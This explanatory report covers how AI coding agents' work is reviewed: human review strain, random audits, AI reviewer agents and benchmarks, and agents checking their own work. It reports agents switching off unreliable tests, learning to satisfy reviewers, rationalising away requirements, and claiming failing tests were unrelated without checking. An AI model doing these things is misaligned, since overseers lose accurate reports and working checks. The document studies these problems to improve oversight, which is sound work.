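Some teams respond by merging code without review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. These are before-and-after figures from a vendor, so AI may not be the only cause. Osmani finds the rise in unreviewed merges the hardest figure to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

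*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom described difficulty reviewing agents' code and treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. A person who approves code on that basis adds little to what the tests already check.

In extreme cases, agents produce more code than a person can review. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) mentions a developer whose agents produced 164 pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 that humans had written in the previous three years. Even at 20 minutes each, reading them would take 18 hours a day.

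Relying on coding agents may also gradually weaken people's understanding of the code. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of these agents. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 respondents), followed by losing their own understanding of the code (12). People learn a codebase largely by working on it, so if agents do most of that work, fewer people will be able to give the informed approval that this view demands.

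### Smaller changes, riskier changes and the order of reading

One reply is to send reviewers less code at a time. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-written pull request of 13,000 lines. According to Osmani, the code wasn't necessarily bad, but nobody had the capacity to review it. An agent can usually break up such a change easily, and each part will probably be simpler, which should help if reviewers accept mistakes because the code is complex. But the amount of code stays the same, and someone still has to consider how the parts work together. In the shop example, the discount function looks right on its own, and the mistake is in how the checkout calls it.

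Another approach is to focus reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure or interfaces that several teams share should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials of a version of this at Meta. A language model estimates how likely each change is to cause a failure in the live product. The first trial covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The method added a reviewer, chosen for recent experience with the relevant code and with the author. It also showed a warning if the author tried to merge without an expert's approval, which the author could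 override by giving a reason.

Reviewers commented more and authors revised more. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. In a second trial, on more than 5,000 changes, a better method of picking the additional reviewer led to 9.94% more comments from that person.

The results show that a firm can direct expert attention with little effort, but not that fewer faults reached users, because the main measure of success was the model's own risk score. Authors could see the warning and the lines that triggered it, so some may have edited those lines without making the change safer. Routing by risk also depends on recognising risk in advance, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Routing by risk also weakens the original view, because it accepts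 that nobody will read some of the code.

An easier habit is to read the code before the agent's summary. The engineer at Trail of Bits found Claude's account of the Vendetect crash plausible even though it blamed the wrong function. Someone who reads the account first is likely to look for signs that it is true. A reviewer could instead use the original request to note which parts of the program should change and which cases matter, read the code with those in mind, and only then read the summary and check its claims.

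Reading the code before the agent's description has a drawback, because a good description helps people find their way around a large change. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that the way agents describe their pull requests is associated with how reviewers respond, though this may be because simpler or better changes are easier to describe. Reading the code first is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence for it so far. An experiment could compare the two orders on changes with known faults.

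### What a clean audit of 60 changes shows

People who can't read every change carefully can do a deep audit of a random sample. Someone who had no part in the original approval goes back to the request, reads all of the changed code, reruns the tests on a clean copy and works through the difficult cases. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose which changes to audit will tend to pick the ones that already look suspicious, and will learn little about the rest.

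Suppose a team audits 60 randomly chosen changes from the many it approved last quarter and finds no faults. If a share *p* of all the approved changes is faulty, the chance that 60 random ones are all sound is

(1 − *p*)^60.

With *p* at 5%, this chance is 4.6%, so a clean audit would be unlikely if 5% or more of the changes were faulty. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for *p* gives 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of changes audited gives approximately the same limit.

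This assumes the audit catches every faulty change. If auditors have only a 50% chance of spotting each one, a clean result limits the rate of faults they would spot to 4.9%, so the true rate could be twice that.

| Changes audited | Faulty changes found | Upper limit on the fault rate if the audit misses nothing | Upper limit if it misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 15.3% |
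| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The limit applies to the share of approved changes that contain errors. It does not give the reviewers' false approval rate, because the sample contains none of the changes they rejected. The limit also covers only one agent over one period, so a team that switches to a new model needs a new sample.

Auditing 60 changes at two hours each takes 120 hours, whereas reading all 2,000 with the same care would take 4,000. But the audit doesn't catch faults in the changes it didn't sample, and a fault rate just under 4.9% would still leave about 97 faulty changes among the 2,000. That may be acceptable for the wording on a web page but not for payments. If one change in 20 affects payments, a sample of 60 will include about three of them, far too few to estimate the fault rate for payments. The team would have to draw a separate sample of payment changes or have someone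 read them all.

Random audits also make risk-based review safer, because a team can sample the changes that it judged low-risk and merged unread. Serious faults among them would show that the sorting doesn't work. To estimate how many faults the auditors miss, the team can mix in some changes with known faults, without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors find 15 of 20 such faults but none in 60 real changes, the upper limit on the share of real changes with serious faults would be about 6.5% rather than 5%, provided the real faults are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

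## The view that a second AI should review the work

A reviewer agent is an AI system, separate from the run that wrote the code, that inspects a change and reports problems. The case for using one starts with the shortage of human reviewers. A firm whose agents write twice as much code can run twice as many reviewer agents, but it can't easily double its experienced engineers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

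The second argument is that finding one fault usually takes less work than writing the whole change. The agent that added the shop's discount had to find the right place in the checkout, write the rule and leave everything else working. A reviewer who suspects that the discount applies to each item can prove it with one basket of two £25 items. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer using a small fraction of the writer's computation still caught a large share of known serious faults.

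This argument applies only to proving a change wrong. A reviewer that finds no errors has not proved the change correct, and proving that could take as much work as writing the change.

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents are now capable enough to make traditional human review unnecessary. This is the boldest version of the view, and the companies that build reviewer agents make more modest claims.

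### CriticGPT

RLHF works poorly when human raters approve wrong answers, and the idea of using a second AI reviewer came partly from this problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to help the raters with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written.

The researchers needed code with known faults to train the critic, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with ordinary RLHF.

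For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

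CriticGPT also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims tends to have higher recall, the share of real problems it finds, but lower precision, the share of its warnings that are right. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote reviews that were more precise than the model's and about as thorough. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

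In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

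The programs in these tests were short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files, which a reviewer of a coding agent's work often has to do.

### Reading more than the changed lines

Most early review tools gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can miss errors that involve the rest of the project. Suppose a diff changes the shop's discount function to expect a basket total, while an old page elsewhere in the project still calls it with single items. The diff looks fine because the old page isn't in it. A reviewer with the whole project can search for every place that calls the function, and one that can run code can test the old page.

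The same search can also show that a suspicion is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues had GPT-5 review recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the project and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because it could check its suspicions. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

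*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer exposed an error by running the code. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent added a new route for data that is only partly valid, and wrote in its transcript that this route would still use the registered functions. The reviewer registered a function that always returns 999 and tried both routes. The old route returned 999 and the new one returned 1, so the new route was ignoring the registered function.

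The reviewer got the idea for this check from the transcript. Luo and colleagues tested whether transcripts help in general, using 339 changes that agents had written and 882 review comments that a model had generated by comparing those changes with reference solutions. Reviewers using GPT-5.6 Sol made the same points as 23.0% of those comments, on average, when given the diff and the project. Adding the full transcript raised this to 25.9%, and adding a condensed map of the transcript, with links to the evidence, raised it to 30.4%. Adding only the agent's messages raised it to 29.0% and used fewer tokens than the map. These percentages probably understate how many real faults the reviewers found, because a change can differ from a reference solution without being wrong.

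### A reviewer for users and a reviewer for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score code while it trains its coding models. Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same reviewer for this scoring and for reviewing the agents' work, though it would be convenient.

In training, researchers mainly want a check to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can tolerate false alarms. The check can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. An AI that reviews work for users has to deal with vague requests, incomplete specifications and local conventions. If it insists on something the developer never intended, it wastes the developer's time, and after enough false alarms the developer may switch it off.

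Training a coding agent against the reviewer that will later check its work is also risky. The agent may learn to produce whatever the reviewer approves, such as overcautious or stylised code that frustrates users. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward led to the same kind of problem.

### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to get better precision. Trębacz and colleagues justify this with a formula for the value of a comment. If *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* the cost that a true finding saves, *V* the cost of checking any finding and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the expected value is

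*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

Suppose a true finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The value in minutes is then

60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 15.

A comment saves time on average only if *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than 15/70, or about 21%. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes.

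The required probability depends heavily on how serious the fault would be. In general, *p* must exceed (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

| Time a true finding saves | Probability above which the comment pays |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |

A reviewer should mention even a faint suspicion that customers can see each other's orders, but should be fairly sure before mentioning a small inefficiency. Some comments aren't worth making even when they are right. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in someone's private notes might save two minutes, but checking the comment would take longer than that.

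With the 60-minute figures, a comment can pass the formula even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. The stronger reason for OpenAI's choice is that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and then its correct findings save nothing either. The formula treats each comment separately, so it leaves out this effect unless *F* includes the loss of trust.

OpenAI lets teams use written instructions to set how much the reviewer reports, from only critical and certain faults to as much as possible. That seems sensible, because a payments team and someone writing a throwaway script should want different settings.

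### Accepted comments and missed faults

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its coding agent wrote alone. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Within OpenAI, where the reviewer checks every pull request, 52.7% of its comments lead to a change.

These are good results for a tool that people are free to ignore, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Suppose a batch of changes contains 40 faults. One reviewer makes 10 comments, each correctly identifying a different fault, and the developers act on all of them. Its acceptance rate is 100%, but it misses 30 faults. Another reviewer makes 60 comments, of which 30 correctly identify different faults, and the developers act on those 30. Its acceptance rate is 50%, but it misses only 10 faults.

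An author may also follow a mistaken comment because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct one because the fault seems unimportant. So acceptance is an imperfect measure of precision as well. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on agents' code, or that people who delegate work to an agent are less inclined to revise it. Also, 64% of the agent-written pull requests got no comment, and the deployment figures don't show how many of those were faulty.

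A better sign would be that fewer merged changes need repairs later. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen this at OpenAI, but they give no numbers. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Outside OpenAI, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. It reports that developers adopted suggestions from AI agents significantly less often than those from people. Human reviewers also gave broader feedback, for instance about testing and how the code works.

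### Anthropic's team of agents

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a slower and more expensive kind of review. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. The system tries to verify each suspected bug, drops those that seem to be false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. The developer gets one summary comment, plus comments on the relevant lines. Larger or more complex changes get more agents.

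An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this was practical for teams with many pull requests. At $20 each, reviewing 100 pull requests a day would cost $2,000. Going by the 60-minute example, though, one true finding could easily justify the cost of a review.

Anthropic runs the system on nearly all its pull requests. The share that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started doing so. The system finds issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, which average 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines, which average 0.5. It once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people logging in to a live service. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it. At TrueNAS, which makes storage software, the system found an older bug that was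 silently wiping stored encryption keys. The bug was in code next to the changes under review.

Anthropic says that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46% or 53%, because the two companies count different things. If a developer thinks a comment is wrong or trivial and ignores it without marking it, the comment would not count against Anthropic's system but would count against OpenAI's, because the code did not change. Neither company's announcement gives a recall figure for faults in ordinary use.

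Anthropic's system does not approve pull requests. The company leaves that decision to a person.

### How many known faults reviewers find

To measure a reviewer's recall, researchers need code changes with known faults. They usually trace a fixed bug back to the pull request that introduced it, give that pull request to the reviewer without mentioning the bug, and check whether any comment identifies it.

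In March 2026, AI reviewers did poorly on two benchmarks. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 174 bugs from the projects behind SWE-bench. The model found 27.0% of them in a single pass over the diff, and 32.8% when the researchers had it look again for anything it had missed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) had a coding agent revise 184 pull requests using each review tool's comments, then ran tests based on what human reviewers had asked for. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests with Claude Code's comments and 20.1% with Codex's. Claude Code made about four times as many comments, 7.3 per pull request against 1.8. But the two tied at 38.1% on tests of how the program behaves, so the extra comments helped only with the structure of the code.

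By October the best results were much higher. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRBugBench, which has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so the best current figure may be higher.

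Half of the CRBugBench tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before the change was merged, and half use bugs that were found only afterwards. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first kind and 64.2% of the second. The second figure is more relevant to a team that wants to catch bugs its human reviewers miss.

The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, also built 800 tasks from two of the company's private projects. Scores on these were up to 25.5% lower than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private projects were visible from the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public ones, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap in scores. Reviewers also did worse on larger diffs and on diffs that mixed several kinds of change.

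The reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In a few cases they accepted a false statement in the pull request's description. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more than the GPT models and found a few bugs that way. On one task, it downloaded about 25 archived web pages to show that a video downloader failed on most of the live-stream pages it tested.

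AI reviewers also miss security vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes that each introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The share of vulnerabilities found ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, with GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 close behind Grok. Twenty-three of the vulnerabilities were not found by any model.

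In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program using memory after it had been released. All eight models commented on the file. Four said that the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models described a logic error. A developer who followed such advice could easily change the code and leave the vulnerability in place, and the comment would then count as accepted.

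### How often they raise false alarms

Neither CRBugBench nor SecPRBench measures false alarms. A comment that doesn't match the known fault may describe another real one, so the researchers can't simply count it as wrong. *CR-Bench* uses an AI judge to sort every comment into a match for the known fault, another valid suggestion, or noise that wastes the reader's time. When GPT-5.2 made a second pass to look for missed bugs, it found six more in every hundred, but noise rose from about 16% of its comments to about 34%. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, noise rose from about 26% to 52%.

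*SpecGuardBench* (2026) measures both kinds of error on a related job, in which agents build checks for other programs from a written specification. Across 291 tasks, the four agents missed a violation in 18–35% and rejected a correct program in 15–27%. Only 45–63% of the checks were right on both counts. A test of recall alone would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol clearly higher than GLM 5.3, because it caught violations on eight percentage points more of the tasks, but it also rejected correct programs on eight points more.

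| Benchmark | Faults to find | Best recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CR-Bench* | 174 bugs in Python projects | 32.8% | About 34% of that reviewer's comments |
| CRBugBench | 1,000 bugs in public projects | 71.9% | Not measured |
| SecPRBench | 265 security vulnerabilities | 78.1% | Not measured |
| *SpecGuardBench* | Violations of a specification in 291 tasks | 82% | Correct programs rejected in 15–27% of tasks, depending on the agent |

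False alarms cause more trouble when the coding agent is good, because they make up a larger share of the reviewer's objections. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of wrong changes and objects to 20% of right ones, which is within the ranges for *SpecGuardBench*. If 30 of 100 changes are wrong, it catches 24 of them and objects to 14 of the 70 right ones, so 63% of its objections are justified. If the coding agent improves and only 5 of 100 changes are wrong, the same reviewer catches 4 of them and objects to 19 right ones, so only 17% of its objections are justified.

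By the earlier formula, an objection that saves 60 minutes when it is right has to be right more than 21% of the time to save time overall. This reviewer saved time with the weaker coding agent, but with the better one its average objection takes more time than it saves, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed. Reviewers need to become more precise as coding agents improve, which is another argument for OpenAI's priorities.

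### Paying for more review

A reviewer agent can gain recall by doing more work. *Agentic Code Review in the Terminal* (Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that review code in the terminal before a developer opens a pull request. It reports higher precision, but the agents did considerable extra work to explore the project and validate findings. Successful reviews tended to have better planning and less validation afterwards, so more activity doesn't by itself mean a better review.

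CRBugBench compared several ways to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's recall. Asking for a more comprehensive list of findings raised it by 5.3 points at about the same cost. Using several agents or repeated passes raised it by 2.8 points on average and cost 3.7 times as much. The prompt had almost no effect on Opus 5, which already made longer lists. These results suggest that a team should try a better prompt before paying for more agents, though they don't come from a test of Anthropic's product, which has its own way of verifying findings.

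Specialised security tools had mixed effects on SecPRBench. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points at about ten times the typical cost. It found six of the vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed without it, but each of those reports contained more than a dozen findings, so a developer would have had to read through them to find the right one.

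### From better comments to better code

A reviewer's correct finding improves the code only if the fault is then fixed without introducing another. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a fully automatic pipeline in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score on Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro did not change significantly. The benchmark's tests are faulty enough that they could have hidden a modest improvement. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that finding a larger share of the faults leads directly to better software.

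Most supporters would rather pair the AI reviewer with a person. The CRBugBench researchers calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. They did not run a new experiment with people. The 50% comes from their choice of tasks, in which human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. The agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points.

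The sum is correct only if people keep finding everything they found before. They might instead check less carefully once they know an agent has already looked, or spend their time on its comments. The researchers cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

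A team could test this on its own work by having people review some changes before seeing the agent's comments and others afterwards, with a few known faults in each group. Until such evidence exists, the CRBugBench paper supports letting agents both write and review a change only if it is small and a mistake would do little harm. For anything more consequential, it calls for an accountable person to make the final decision.

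## The view that the agent can check itself if it must show evidence

The agent that wrote a change is well placed to check it. It has just read the request and the relevant files, and it can run the program and fix any mistakes it finds immediately. A reviewer has to work out what the code is for, write a comment and wait for a revision. If agents fixed most of their own mistakes first, human and AI reviewers would have much less to do.

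Supporters of this view require the agent to produce evidence, such as the output of a test run, that somebody else can inspect or reproduce. The music-streaming company Spotify uses agents to make changes across thousands of software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025), agents without such checks often write code that "simply doesn't work".

### What the agent does before it stops

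The simplest method is to tell the agent to build the program and run its tests before it finishes. Because an agent can ignore an instruction, Spotify enforces the checks with software that the agent doesn't control.

This software selects the checks that apply to each component. If it finds a configuration file for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs, it runs the Maven check. The agent can request verification at any time without being told which commands will run. After a failure, it gets only the most relevant error messages, which leaves more of its limited working memory for the task. Claude Code also supports a *stop hook*, a command that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. Spotify uses the hook to run all the relevant checks, and if one fails, the user gets an error message instead of a pull request.

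These checks cover formatting, building and testing. They don't stop an agent from doing more than the user asked, such as rewriting unrelated code or switching off an unreliable test. Spotify therefore also sends the original prompt and the diff to a language model, which can veto the change. The model vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the agent then corrects its work about half the time, so roughly one session in eight ends with a rejected change. Spotify had not yet evaluated the model's judgments, so some of the vetoes may be mistaken.

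The agent can also write a failing test first. Suppose a user reports that the shop charges £50 for two £25 items instead of £45. The agent writes a test that expects £45, runs it on the old code and confirms that it fails. Then it changes the checkout and runs the test again. The first failure shows that the test can detect the fault, whereas a test that has only ever passed might not run the checkout code at all.

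The agent can also reread the request item by item. It would split the discount rule into "10% off", "only above £40" and "on the whole basket", then find the code and the test for each part. Finally, it can attach the command it ran and the output to each claim in its report. A reader can then see that a test run supports "all tests pass" but that the report gives no evidence for "the payment page works".

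### Which tests to run

Agents often break something that used to work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long series of requests, and such breakages accounted for 37–55% of each model's first failures.

The project's existing tests should catch some of this damage, but they often don't run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

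General advice about testing can make an agent's work worse. *TDAD* (2026) measured how many previously passing tests an agent broke on 100 tasks, using the small model Qwen3-Coder 30B. The agent broke 6.08% of them with no special instructions, 9.94% when prompted to write tests first, and 1.82% when a tool listed the existing tests its change might affect. A stronger model may need less help, but the result suggests that agents benefit more from specific information than from a reminder to be careful.

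### Output from an older version

Test output is evidence only about the version of the code that was tested. If an agent runs the tests and then makes one more edit, the output no longer describes the code it submits. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) presents software that stores a fingerprint of the exact code with each result, so that it can reject results from another version.

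Outdated test output can also mislead the agent itself. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correct programs along with test output and asked it to revise them, but let it leave them unchanged. In 135 attempts, it broke the program 4 times when the output was current and 34 times when the output came from an earlier, faulty version. One program had been repaired by changing a shift of 12 to 4. A model that received the old error output changed it back to 12.

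Even with current output, another round of revision can do harm. Let *q* be the share of programs that are right, *α* the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and *β* the chance that it breaks a right one. One more revision changes the share of right programs by

(1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*.

If *α* is 20% and *β* is 5%, revising increases the share of correct programs when that share is below 80% and reduces it when it is above 80%. When Gao, Yang and Yang forced a smaller model to keep revising with current output, 82.0% of its programs were right after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. It is sensible to keep the last version that passed and return to it if a revision fails. In a further experiment, this prevented all the observed damage to correct programs, though the model also repaired fewer of the wrong ones. Current agents are far more capable than these models, so their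 values of *α* and *β* will differ, but the more often an agent is right, the more correct programs needless revisions could break.

### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning when they only reread their answers, without outside feedback. They did better at programming when they could see the results of running their code. As the title of *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests, they had more trouble finding mistakes than correcting them.

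*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that these results are too old to tell us how well current agents correct themselves. But it also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the model's age. A second opinion from another call to the model adds no outside evidence if that call sees only the same record. Running the program does add outside evidence, because the result doesn't come from the model.

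In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared several kinds of self-correction on the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. They used GPT-5.6-Luna and ran each method four times.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No added self-correction | 44.3% | $0.64 |
| Check the work against each requirement | 44.3% | $0.65 |
| Write general feedback and revise, over several rounds | 46.2% | $2.02 |
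| Write and run a checking program | 46.2% | $0.81 |
| Report doubtful choices before coding, then reconsider them | 50.2% | $0.90 |

Results for the same method typically varied by two to four percentage points between runs, so the gains of two points could easily be due to chance. Checking each requirement made no difference on average, even though it sounds like the most thorough method.

Wang and Zhang think this is because an agent often considers a correct approach, then talks itself into one that doesn't meet the requirement. One task was to extend the Python library cattrs so that a user could supply new data for fields that had failed to convert. The task also required preserving the fields that had already converted. The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose a design that could overwrite the others. In its reasoning, the agent called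 this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". An agent that has accepted such an excuse will probably accept it again when it checks its work.

Their own method, in the last row of the table, sends the agent a message just before it starts coding, written as if it came from the people who wrote the task. In it, they say they may revise the description and ask where the agent decided to handle a requirement differently, rather than whether it made a mistake. The next message explains that this was untrue and tells the agent to check each of those choices against the original request. In the cattrs case, the agent went back to its first plan and passed all 69 tests, whereas it had failed two without the method.

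The framing seemed to matter. The agent solved 49.6% of the tasks when the question came with the story about revising the task. When the researchers asked the question directly, it solved 43.4%, the same as with no self-correction. This is only suggestive, because they ran each version once and the difference was seven tasks. The full method also helped two other models on DeepSWE, by 3.8 and 5.5 points, but one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did worse than usual on tasks where it had three or more doubtful choices to reconsider.

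Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the models to self-correct.

### Tests that agents write for their own code

Agents can write thorough tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used mutation testing, which deliberately introduces faults into code, to compare agents' tests with tests written by people. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for people's tests.

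A high score of this kind shows that the tests detect changes to the code, but not that the code was right to begin with. Suppose the agent reads "10% off baskets over £40" as a discount on *items* over £40. It writes the checkout that way, along with a test that expects two £25 items to cost £50. The test passes, and if a colleague later corrects the checkout, the test will fail. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as code and tests that are consistent with each other but not with the specification.

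Faulty code can also lead a model to write faulty tests, even if the model understood the request. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gave models programs with bugs and asked for tests. Only 2.98% of the tests exposed the bug by failing on the faulty program and passing on the corrected one. Many others treated the faulty behaviour as correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. This is a good reason for the agent to write tests before the code, when it can rely only on the request, though writing them first won't help if it has misread the request.

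Some tests don't run the difficult part of the program. A *mock* is a stand-in for another piece of software, such as a fake payment service that always accepts the card. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which may make tests easier to generate but worse at checking how real components work together. The plugin that passed its test in 19 milliseconds and then hung in the real program is an example of this problem.

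### How much a passing self-test tells an outsider

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current agents. The researchers had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages. They ran hidden tests after each stage but didn't tell the agent the results.

In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test run before it stopped passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the last run failed, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests. For Opus 5.5, the best agent overall, the hidden-test pass rate was almost the same after a pass (68.6%) as after a failure (68.1%).

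Mistakes left over from earlier stages don't fully explain why a passing self-test was weak evidence of correct work. The evidence was weak even when the previous stage had gone well. A passing self-test was right in 71.3% of those cases, but about 70% of all such stages passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, agents didn't notice the error 94.9% of the time, and a passing self-test was right only 24.5% of the time.

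The agents often wrote tests for every stated requirement but got the expected results wrong. In 34 of a sample of 60 stages where this happened, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the hidden test required. In the other 26, that behaviour followed from the specification or the existing code.

Failing self-tests had little effect either. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they said the failure was unrelated or had been there before. They had checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the starting code. A stop hook could require that check, which usually takes one extra command.

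Despite these figures, testing may still help the agent, which may have found and fixed a dozen faults before its tests passed. But since it tends to keep working until they pass, the final result is little evidence of whether the code has faults the tests don't cover.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether writing tests leads to more correct work. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. When they told Kimi not to write test files, it solved 13 fewer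 of the 500 tasks and used about half as many input tokens.

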